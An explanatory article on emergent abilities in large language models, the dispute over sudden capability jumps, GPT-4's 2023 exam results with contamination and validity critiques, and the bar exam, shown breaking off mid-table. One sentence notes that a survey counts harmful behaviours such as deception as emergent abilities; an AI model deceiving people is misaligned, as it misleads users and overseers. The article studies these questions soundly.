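# Emergent capabilities in large language models: exam passing, developer surprise and the dispute over sudden jumps

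## What an emergent ability is

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT writes its answers by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation. Developers train these models on very large collections of text. Some models can add numbers, translate French and answer legal questions, although developers did not write rules for these tasks. Some have also passed examinations for lawyers and doctors.

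Researchers use the term "emergent ability" in several senses. Most commonly, it means an ability that small models lack and larger models have.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that journalists and members of the US Congress have taken up the term, often with some confusion about what it means. The worry is that a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, could appear without warning in the next larger model, before anybody had prepared for it. Whether that worry is justified depends on four separate questions: whether anybody intended the ability, whether anybody foresaw it, whether it appeared suddenly, and, if it did, whether the jump was in the model or in the way somebody scored it.

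### How a model learns to predict text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns these tokens into probabilities using a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

The parameters start as random numbers. Training then repeats one step many times. The network receives a stretch of text and gives its probabilities for the next token. The training program compares these with the token that actually follows and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The programmers specify how the network learns from text, but not how it should arrive at any particular answer.

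The measure of success is the loss. Each token brings a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, and the loss is the average of these penalties over all N tokens of a text:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

If the model gave a token a probability of 1, the loss on that token is 0. The loss rises to 0.69 for a probability of one half and to 4.6 for one in a hundred, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

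The "scale" of a language model's training can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of text or the amount of computation. Papers often measure it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The three measures mostly rise together, but not always. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made the term "emergent abilities" common, points out that the model Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the model Gopher but took similar compute to train.

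Loss falls predictably with scale. As training compute C increases, loss roughly follows the curve L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b), where L₀, a and b are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. Such a formula is called a scaling law. Wei and colleagues report that these curves span more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer can estimate a large model's loss before training it.

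The score on a single task need not follow such a curve. The loss is an average over all the text, and any one skill affects only a small share of the tokens, so a model can become much better at long division with almost no change in the loss. Most tests also record only whether an answer is right. On a question with four options, a small model might give the right option a probability of 10% and a larger one 30%, but both score zero if they give one of the wrong options 35%. A slightly larger model that makes the right option the most probable gets full marks. On six tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers improved among small models while their scores stayed close to chance.

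Some techniques change what a model can do at a given size. In few-shot prompting, a user puts a few solved examples in the model's input before the new problem, without training the model further. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Post-training follows the text-prediction stage (pre-training) and trains the model further on instructions, on human preferences between answers, or on problems whose answers a program can check.

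### The definition of 2022

Wei and colleagues, most of them then at Google, collected published results from other papers. They called an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They took the idea from *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), a blog post by the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, who used "emergence" for qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale. Steinhardt had taken the idea from an essay on physics.

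That essay is *More Is Different* (1972), by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore work out everything else from them, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear" and each level needs its own research. One of his examples is superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists knew all the necessary laws for 30 years before they explained it. Another is the crystal, whose atoms sit at regularly spaced points even though the laws are the same at every point in space.

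In a language model, the quantity is scale and the new property is an ability. Wei and colleagues described a pattern in which performance stays near random guessing until the model reaches some critical scale, then climbs well above it. They compared this to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Their catalogue of abilities ranges from arithmetic to answering questions in Persian. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) put the total at 137 in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the literature since. The catalogue also includes techniques such as chain of thought, which is listed because it beat plain prompting on mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more.

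*Emergence* (2025), which traces the concept from physics to computer science, counts more than 5,500 citations of the paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still begins its account of the subject with the same definition, adding the word "suddenly", and also notes the objection that the jumps may come from the choice of metric.

### Sharpness and unpredictability

The 2022 definition doesn't mention suddenness. CSET points out that it also leaves out unpredictability, although other passages of the paper make clear that both matter. Read literally, the definition is too broad. It would cover the skills of a professional basketball player, who lacked them at age five but acquired them gradually.

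Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, named the two missing properties sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that an ability goes from absent to present over a small increase in scale. Unpredictability means that nobody could have foreseen from smaller models at what scale the ability would appear. Steinhardt's post had already distinguished "emergence" from "phase transitions", reserving the second term for sharp changes. Uranium is an example of a sharp change, since it sustains a nuclear reaction only above a certain amount, while trades specialise gradually as a population grows.

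An ability can have either property without the other. The scores below are invented. Six models take the same tests, and each was trained with ten times as much compute as the one before.

| Task (% correct) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling 3-letter words backwards | 0 | 94 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Spelling 4-letter words backwards | 0 | 0 | 93 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
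| Spelling 5-letter words backwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 97 | 98 |
| Spelling 6-letter words backwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 97 |
| Crossword clues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| Chess puzzles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The first four models are enough to show that each extra letter delays the jump by one model. This pattern correctly predicts a jump at model 5 for six letters, so that ability is sharp and predictable. The ability to solve crossword clues is gradual and unpredictable. Three zeros in a row give no hint that the fourth model will solve anything, so nobody could foresee where the ability begins, but from there the score rises by eight or nine points per model. The ability to solve chess puzzles is both sharp and unpredictable. All of these abilities satisfy the 2022 sentence, but only the chess puzzles fit the paper's surrounding description.

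Whether an ability is predictable also depends on the evidence the forecaster uses. The six-letter row begins with four zeros, and anyone who extended that row alone would forecast a fifth. Wei and colleagues claimed only that extrapolating from the scores of smaller models will not predict the ability. Other evidence, such as the neighbouring rows here, may still predict it.

How sharp a transition looks depends on how far apart the models are in scale. Commonly used models came in sizes of about 13 billion, 70 billion and more than 150 billion parameters. Anna Rogers and Alexandra Luccioni argue in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) that the transition would probably look smooth if there were sizes in between. The table has the same weakness, because performance could rise gradually within a tenfold step in compute without anyone measuring it.

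### Abilities that nobody trained for

Many writers use "emergent", without reference to scaling curves, to describe something a model can do that its developers did not explicitly train it to do. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find the word used this way for numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning, among others. CSET's definition is the broadest. Because programmers design only the simple structure of the network and its learning algorithm, CSET counts every ability the network acquires as emergent, or "discovered, not designed". This definition does not require that small models lack the ability or that it appear suddenly.

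If the definition is so broad that every ability counts as emergent, the word no longer distinguishes some abilities from others. CSET itself says that examples of emergence are so common that they limit the term's usefulness.

"Not trained for" is also ambiguous. Rogers and Luccioni identify two readings. The first is that the training data contained nothing relevant to the ability. They know of no evidence that this has ever happened, and evidence would be hard to get because companies keep their training text secret, and even for open models researchers lacked a method for relating an answer to everything in the data that might have contributed to it. The second is that the data contained relevant material without the developers knowing. On that reading, they write, training a model becomes "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

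### A simpler description inside the system

Krakauer and colleagues, who work on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argue that neither usage captures what Anderson meant. In their field, a system shows emergence when a new, simpler description is enough to predict its behavior, so an observer can ignore the underlying details. Their example is a fluid. In principle, someone could track the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics can predict the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as total mass and pressure. This replacement of many small variables by a few large ones is called coarse-graining, and it need not happen abruptly.

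They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description;
- the system goes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, into an organisation that allows a new description;
- the system compresses information internally and puts the compressed form to use;
- it finds new basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, in which to encode regularities;
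- abilities that it gained on one task help it with different ones.

Emergence is harder to prove in a language model than in a fluid. A fluid's parts are simple and nearly identical, and its large-scale patterns form without anyone adjusting the parts individually. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts every parameter individually to fit an enormous body of human writing, so an impressive answer may show only what training put there. Test scores can't settle whether a capability is emergent, so researchers have to look inside the network and find a simpler description of how it produces its answers.

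The closest example Krakauer and colleagues give is a small model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it, and scaling played no part in this. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious about the example, because another study described the supposed board as a large collection of separate rules of thumb and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to predict moves.

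### One example: translation

Take a model that translates French into English, after training on web text in which both languages occur. Is the ability emergent?

Under the 2022 definition, whether a model's ability to translate is emergent depends on how smaller models in the same family perform. It is emergent if they produce gibberish, but not if the smallest already translates well. Published results suggest that it is emergent, since Berti and colleagues count French–English translation among the tasks whose scores jumped even under a metric that gives partial credit.

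The ability is emergent in CSET's broad sense because nobody designed it. It is not emergent if "not trained for" means that the data contained nothing relevant, because the data included French text and very probably some translated sentences. The ability might surprise developers who did not know about the French, until they looked through the data.

A model does not necessarily copy its translations from its training text. In a study reviewed by Berti and colleagues, Wang and colleagues measured how closely a model's output followed the frequency of related phrases in its training text. They used Pythia, a family of open models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. As model size increased, the connection grew stronger on trivia questions but weaker on translation, and larger models produced more word sequences that the training text did not contain.

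By Krakauer and colleagues' standard, a network's ability to translate French into English would be a serious candidate for emergence if the network turned the French into a compact, language-neutral representation and wrote the English from that. It would not qualify if the network had stored millions of separate phrase pairs, however good the translations. Chen and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, looked for a similar kind of representation in 20 open models and six languages. They found that fewer than 1% of the artificial neurons were specifically related to language. Switching off the neurons that all the languages shared did disproportionately more harm than switching off those tied to a single language, and this tendency grew over successive generations of models. The finding is suggestive, but a description that predicted translations without reference to the parameters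 would be much stronger evidence of emergence.

### Why newer models fit the definition badly

The 2022 definition is based on comparing models of different sizes, which made sense at the time because developers often trained families of similar models that differed mainly in scale. But Wei and colleagues reported exceptions. On 14 tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two other models, with 137 and 175 billion, did not, possibly because PaLM had better data or a different design. Human judges also gave higher ratings to InstructGPT, a post-trained OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters, than to much larger models. The researchers concluded that scale is not the only way to unlock an ability, and that later research may make an ability possible in smaller models.

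Since late 2024 the exceptions have become a main source of progress. OpenAI's o1 and the "reasoning models" after it begin as ordinary language models. They then go through reinforcement learning in post-training, where the model attempts mathematics or programming problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more probable. Such a model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and it can spend more computation on harder problems. Berti and colleagues report that o1 scored 83.3% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 13.4%.

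A jump like that is hard to place on the 2022 chart. Computation done while answering adds no parameters and does not count as training compute. Reinforcement learning does add training compute, but an operation used on attempts at mathematics problems does not have the same effect as one used on predicting web pages. Two models with the same number of parameters and the same pre-training may differ greatly in what they can do. Under the strict definition, the better model's extra abilities are not emergent because neither model is larger, though most people who use the word would call them a prime example.

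Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Ye and colleagues that shows the effect in models of modest size, from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers rewarded the models for correct results and also for longer answers with explicit intermediate steps. The models began to backtrack, check their own work and try alternatives, and the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 23%. With models of the same size but a reward for correctness alone, such searching appeared in only one of the combinations of model and subject that the researchers tried.

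*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) raises a different objection, that the 2022 definition describes the shape of a curve and leaves out the mechanism that produces it. In the paper's thought experiment, developers have only ever used models large enough to acquire every ability with ease. Nobody would know how small models perform, so nobody could call any ability emergent in the 2022 sense, even though the large models would be exactly the same.

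Berti and colleagues, who have since revised their survey, do not settle on a replacement. They keep the 2022 definition for the main part of their review. In a section on reasoning models, they conclude that behaviours such as self-checking depend less on scale alone than on what the training rewards. For harmful behaviours such as deception, they explicitly drop the link to model size and call any ability emergent if it develops implicitly, which is close to CSET's broad sense. They adopt the standard of Krakauer and colleagues as a test for the most convincing cases, and add that no one has tested most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 catalogue against it.

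All three meanings therefore appear in a single survey. This reflects the literature fairly, but quoting the survey requires care. It calls planning and self-reflection emergent abilities of the new generation, largely based on comparisons between OpenAI's reasoning models and GPT-4o. These compare two ways of training. To show that planning is emergent in the 2022 sense, researchers would have to apply the same reinforcement learning to models of different sizes, allow each the same computation per answer, and find that the small ones cannot plan.

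## GPT-4's exam results of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 34 results on tests written for people, from university entrance exams to theory papers for sommeliers. The best-known result is from a simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. OpenAI wrote that it "did no specific training for these exams". If so, the model learned to pass them as a by-product of being trained to predict text.

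### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the most recent official past papers available to the public, or on practice exams it bought in study books for 2022 and 2023. Outside collaborators ran the bar exam.

In the multiple-choice sections, OpenAI gave GPT-4 several solved questions from a similar exam before the new question. OpenAI's published sample has five art history questions, each with a paragraph of reasoning and the correct letter. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for the new question before choosing a letter. This method combines few-shot prompting with chain of thought. Human candidates get no worked examples during the exam, though most will have studied some beforehand.

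The wording of a prompt can change a model's score, and someone who tries many prompts on one exam may settle on one that happens to suit its questions. OpenAI therefore used two versions of most exams. Its staff tested their methods on the practice version, then ran the held-out version once for the reported score. The exceptions were the biology olympiad and a self-assessment test for physicians, which had no practice version, and two mathematics competitions, which OpenAI ran again after discovering that a bug had limited the length of the answers.

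GPT-4 answered each free-response question once. One or two outside contractors with experience grading formal essays marked each essay, and OpenAI marked the other answers itself using the official rubrics.

Some questions included pictures, which GPT-4 could process but GPT-3.5 could not. In most multiple-choice sections, a model without image input received only a meaningless file name in place of the picture. For free-response questions, OpenAI's staff described the pictures in words. The report lists GPT-4's scores with and without images.

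OpenAI then converted the marks to each exam's own scale, as closely as public information allowed. For the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American universities use to admit graduate students, the formula is

score = 130 + 40 × (share of correct answers).

GPT-4 got 33 of the 40 quantitative questions right, which gives a score of 130 + 40 × 0.825 = 163. That is at about the 80th percentile of the published human scores. Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American pupils take after university-level courses at school, have only five grades. Many candidates share each grade, so OpenAI gave a range of percentiles. In Art History, 14% of candidates get the top grade of 5, so a 5 covers the 86th to the 100th percentile.

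The table below gives eleven of the results, with percentiles in brackets. GPT-4's scores are those with images.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SAT Math (university entrance, out of 800) | 590 (70th) | 700 (89th) |
| LSAT (law school entrance, 120 to 180) | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE Verbal (out of 170) | 154 (63rd) | 169 (99th) |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
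| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 (31st–33rd) | 87 (99th–100th) |
| Certified Sommelier, theory | 58% | 86% |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics competition, out of 150) | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |
| AMC 12 (the same for older pupils, out of 150) | 30 (4th–8th) | 60 (45th–66th) |
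| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 matched the top entrants in the USA Biology Olympiad semifinal but scored below most entrants in the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for younger teenagers. Its AP English Literature grade was the same as GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 already had the top grade in AP Art History, Environmental Science and Psychology, so GPT-4 could not get a higher grade on those exams.

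GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The exam has 25 questions worth six points each, so GPT-4 got five right and GPT-3.5 got six. GPT-4 also got six when tested without images. Random guessing among five options per question would give five correct answers on average, and two more or fewer would be quite normal, so neither model showed any real ability on this exam.

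The Codeforces rating is low partly because of how OpenAI calculated it. Each model attempted ten recent contests, with ten tries per problem, and OpenAI simulated every contest 100 times. The model solved nothing in about half of the simulations, and each of these counted as a rating of 0, which lowered the average. GPT-4's highest rating in a single contest was about 1300, and GPT-3.5's was about 1000.

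### Where the ability came from

A base model is a model that has had only pre-training. OpenAI post-trained GPT-4 using human preferences, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To see what RLHF had contributed, OpenAI gave the multiple-choice questions to both versions. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI inferred that GPT-4's exam performance came mainly from pre-training.

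The base and RLHF versions differed more on single exams. The RLHF version scored lower in AP Microeconomics (76.7%, against 90.0% for the base model) and higher in AP Chemistry (71.7%, against 58.3%). But the microeconomics section has only 30 questions, so the gap is four questions, and differences of that size can arise by chance. The average is better evidence, and it supports OpenAI's inference for multiple-choice questions. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on essays, because a base model has not been trained to follow instructions and would be at a disadvantage.

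The inference applies to the RLHF of 2023 and does not carry over to the post-training of reasoning models such as o1.

"No specific training" also needs qualifying because OpenAI added problems from MATH and GSM-8K, two collections of mathematics questions, to the pre-training text to improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning. The problems made up a tiny fraction of that text and were not SAT or AP papers. But OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to be good at this kind of problem, so the gains in SAT Math and AP Calculus are weaker examples of an unintended ability than those in biology or wine theory.

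### Whether GPT-4 had already seen the questions

A model that has met an exam question in its training text may remember the answer. OpenAI looked for such contamination in three steps:

- a program removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training text, leaving only letters and digits;
- it picked three random stretches of 50 characters from each question, and flagged the question if any of them occurred in the training text;
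- OpenAI worked out the exam score again without the flagged questions, and reported the lower of the two scores.

The share of flagged questions ranged from 0% for Codeforces to 100% for GRE Writing. On the LSAT it was 39%, and GPT-4 got 64% of the flagged questions right against 84% of the others, the opposite of what one would expect if it had memorised them. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, it did better on the flagged questions, scoring 76% against 60%, though only ten questions were unflagged. Across all the exams, removing flagged questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect.

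This conclusion depends on whether the check correctly separated the questions GPT-4 had seen from those it hadn't. A paraphrase is enough to make the check miss a question. An invented example is "Maria has 12 red marbles and gives a third of them to her brother. How many are left?" Without spaces and punctuation, it has 66 characters, and every stretch of 50 includes the word "third". If the training text contains the same question with "a quarter" instead, the program finds no match, although a model that had learned to solve one would have little trouble with the other. Such questions would be counted as unseen, and a comparison between the two groups would then show little difference even if GPT-4 had seen both. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in wording could hide a match, and said that it had not explicitly checked the post-training data.

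Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, called the method "brittle" in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Programming problems gave them better evidence because the problems are dated. GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021. Horace He, an engineer, had found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor tried easy problems from different months of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. Problems do not become that much harder within a week, so GPT-4 had probably memorized the earlier ones. When they entered only a problem's title, GPT-4 produced a link to the contest it came from.

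This does not show that the published exam scores were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI had used recent contests for the Codeforces rating, and they thought the bar exam questions were probably new too. They knew of no clean way to separate the questions by date for most of the other exams, so nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the experiment on those exams.

Later work made the concern about paraphrases more concrete. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) describes models that reached GPT-4's scores on three widely used tests after being deliberately trained on reworded versions of the test questions. This is not evidence that GPT-4 was trained on such paraphrases. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, gives a less artificial example. Meta searched its training text for runs of eight tokens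 that matched test questions, and counted 98% of AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions, as contaminated. It estimated that this had raised scores by 8.5 to 19.9 points, depending on the model. That is much more than "very little effect", though the estimate is rough because only 2% of the questions were left for comparison.

### What an exam measures in a model

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to comparing GPT-4's marks with people's even if the model had never seen any of the questions. Lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, and professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at. A model has also read so many similar questions that it can get by with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs.

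Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a score supports the claim people want to base on it. Examiners can infer a lot from a short paper because they know how people learn. A pupil who can solve eight varied calculus problems, for example, can almost certainly solve a ninth. Somebody has to show that the same inference holds for a model.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put the argument in mathematical form. They describe a concept, such as the haiku, as a rule f* that sorts texts into valid examples (1) and invalid ones (0). Each person or model applies a rule f of its own, which may differ from f*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Somebody who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get them all wrong in the same manner. Examiners can therefore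 choose a small set of questions S such that, for every rule f that a human might follow,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

A model may misunderstand a concept in a way that no human would. It can then answer every exam question about the concept correctly and still misunderstand it, so the exam is a valid test of understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

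Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time both when writing examples and when editing them, and they misclassified roughly a quarter of the examples they were given. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then supplied a word that did not rhyme.

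The researchers compared these failures with human performance only informally, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. It is hard to tell from their data whether the problem is going away. The reasoning model o3-mini almost never contradicted itself when judging examples it had written, while GPT-4o often did. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in another automated test.

Tom Sühr and colleagues approach the question through the theory of psychological testing in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025, revised in 2026), which names GPT-4's table as the most prominent case of the practice. Before comparing two groups on a test, psychologists check for measurement invariance. If X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability and g for the group, the condition is

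F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, two candidates of equal ability should have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If the condition fails, equal scores do not mean equal ability.

GPT-4's results give some reason for doubt. Its GRE Verbal score was in the top 1% of applicants to graduate schools, while its AP English Literature grade was in the bottom quarter of school pupils. The two exams test different skills, but one would not expect the same person to get both results. Sühr and colleagues use personality questionnaires as their worked example, so their objection to academic exams is mainly that the check has not been done, rather than that the exams failed it. They also cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, in which questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality did not predict how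 models behaved in related tasks.

An exam can still be useful if it doesn't measure the same thing in a model as in a person. Even Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of AP questions should score about 95% on another such sample. Exam scores also agree with other signs of progress. OpenAI showed human judges answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 5,214 user prompts, without telling them which model wrote which, and the judges preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. Meta likewise reported that human ratings of its largest Llama 3 model were consistent with its results on standard tests. Human tests also cover abilities that nobody designed into the models. The psychologist Taylor Webb gave GPT-3 a series of tests of reasoning by analogy, and it beat a group of undergraduates on some of them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language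 models aren't people* (2023).

Sühr and colleagues accept part of this. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, often rank models in the same order when researchers rebuild the test with new questions. But the percentages can change a good deal, and the order is stable only among models trained on the same data, a group that human candidates are far outside. GPT-4's table is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at questions of this type. GPT-4 did score higher on the LSAT than 88% of law school applicants, but that implies much less about its legal reasoning than the same score would about an applicant's.

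Many other benchmarks have this weakness. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 38.2% reused human exams or other existing material, about half gave any argument that they measured what they claimed to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. One example is the mathematics competition AIME, which bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score therefore does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend writing new questions rather than reusing old exams, keeping a set of questions secret, and phrasing each question in several ways.

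### Why the table cannot establish emergence

Emergence in the 2022 sense depends on how an ability changes with scale. GPT-4's exam table compares only two models, and OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, citing competition and safety, so outsiders cannot plot the results against scale. Even with the sizes, two points would not show whether performance rose steadily or jumped between them. Nor can anyone attribute the gains to scale alone, since the training data and methods may also have changed. OpenAI published scaling curves for GPT-4's loss and for some programming problems, but not for any exam.

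GPT-3.5 already had some ability on most of the exams. It scored 590 on SAT Math and 58% on the sommelier exam. The rise from 1 to 4 on AP Calculus BC looks most like a jump, but 1 is the lowest grade and covers every mark below the boundary for a 2. Percentiles can also exaggerate a change. GPT-4's LSAT score was 14 points higher than GPT-3.5's, which is less than a quarter of the 60-point scale, but the percentile rose from the 40th to the 88th because so many candidates score near the middle.

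*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* comes closer to filling this gap, with exam results for one family of models at three known sizes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with margins of error.

| Exam | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 53.9 ± 4.9 | 74.2 ± 4.3 | 81.1 ± 3.8 |
| SAT Math | 73.3 ± 4.6 | 91.9 ± 2.8 | 94.9 ± 2.3 |
| AP Calculus | 57.1 ± 16.4 | 54.3 ± 16.5 | 88.6 ± 10.5 |
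| Average of all AP exams | 74.1 ± 3.4 | 87.9 ± 2.5 | 93.5 ± 1.9 |

LSAT, SAT Math and average AP scores rise with model size, but less at the second step than at the first. AP Calculus scores are flat at the first step and then jump by 34 points at the second, more than the margins of error can explain. The smallest model already answered over half of the AP Calculus questions correctly, so the jump is an improvement in an existing ability. To find the size at which models first become able to pass such exams, researchers would have to test models with well under 8 billion parameters, trained in the same way.

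## The bar exam

In most of the United States, people must pass a bar exam before they can practise law. Candidates have usually completed four years of university and three of law school, and most also pay for a preparation course. About one in five still fails on the first attempt. GPT-3.5 scored at about the 10th percentile and GPT-4 at about the 90th, the largest percentile difference between the two models on any exam in OpenAI's table.

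### How the exam works

Many states use the same test, the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. The version in use when OpenAI released GPT-4 took twelve hours over two days and had three parts.

| Part | Task | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Exam (MEE) | 6 essay questions | 3 hours | 120 |
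| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical tasks | 3 hours | 80 |

Most MBE questions describe a dispute and mix relevant details with distracting ones. In one of the NCBE's samples, a train has hit a man's car at a crossing, and the court needs to know whether the train sounded its whistle. A neighbour who did not see the accident will testify that the train always whistles there. The candidate has to decide whether her testimony is admissible and why. It is, because a company's routine practice counts as evidence of what it did on a particular day.

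The essay questions describe similar situations and ask for a legal analysis from memory. In the performance test, candidates get a client's file and a small library of laws and cases, and write a document that a junior lawyer might produce, such as a memo. The library contains all the law they need. It may contradict real law, so they have to set aside the law they know.

The points for the three parts add up to a score out of 400, and a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. Each state sets its own pass mark. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) lists marks from 260 in Alabama, Minnesota and Missouri to 273 in Arizona. New York requires 266, and the most common mark is 270.

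The examiners rescale the raw marks to keep different sittings comparable, so these points are not percentages. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) estimate that a candidate who answers about 60% of the MBE questions correctly gets roughly 133 of the 200 points, or half of New York's pass mark.

### GPT-3.5 in December 2022

Michael Bommarito and Daniel Katz, both law professors, tested a version of GPT-3.5 called text-davinci-003 three months before GPT-4 came out. They bought a practice MBE from the NCBE and tried seven kinds of prompt. Some asked for a single letter, and others for a letter with an explanation. The most successful asked the model to rank its three best options. They also varied settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They ran 107 sample exams in total.

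With the best prompt and settings, GPT-3.5 got 50.3% of the questions right. Guessing would give 25%, the average student gets 68%, and a candidate needs roughly 58–62% to be on track to pass in many states. The 50.3% somewhat overstates the model's typical performance because it comes from the best of many combinations of prompts and settings, which averaged between 42% and 46%.

GPT-3.5 was already at the passing level in two of the seven subjects, evidence (63%) and torts (62%), the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. In criminal law it got only 35%. The score counted only its first choice, but the right answer was among its first two choices 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and among its first three 88% of the time, compared with 75% by chance. Bommarito and Katz had reasoned that a model with no knowledge of a subject would rank the options badly. They suspected that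 the questions' deliberately confusing wording caused some of GPT-3.5's mistakes.

They also trained the model further on 200 practice questions with explanations. All six models trained this way scored worse than the original, so special preparation did not explain the result.

The two researchers had spent thousands of hours on related problems over two decades, and they wrote that GPT-3.5 "significantly exceeds our expectations". But after seeing its score, they predicted that a language model would pass the MBE "in the near future", quite possibly within 18 months. GPT-4 passed it in less than three months. They based this forecast on the rapid improvement of recent models and on anecdotes they had heard about GPT-4, so it was not purely an extrapolation from smaller models.

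### GPT-4 in March 2023

Katz and Bommarito then got early access to GPT-4. With two researchers from Casetext, a company that made AI tools for lawyers, they ran all three parts of the exam on GPT-4 and on an early version of ChatGPT, whose score OpenAI lists under GPT-3.5. They gave the models no worked examples, whereas OpenAI did in its own multiple-choice tests. For the MBE, they used official past questions and ran each combination of prompt and settings three times. The essays and performance tasks came from the July 2022 exam. Katz and colleagues add in the published version of the paper that OpenAI's contamination check found none of their questions in the training text.

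The conditions for the written parts differed from those of a real exam. The researchers split each question into its subquestions, entered them one at a time and turned some of them into full sentences. They did this because both models gave more detailed answers when given one subquestion at a time than when given the whole question.

| Part | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MBE, correct answers | 49.2% | 75.7% |
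| MBE, points out of 200 | 116 | 157 |
| MEE, average mark out of 6 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
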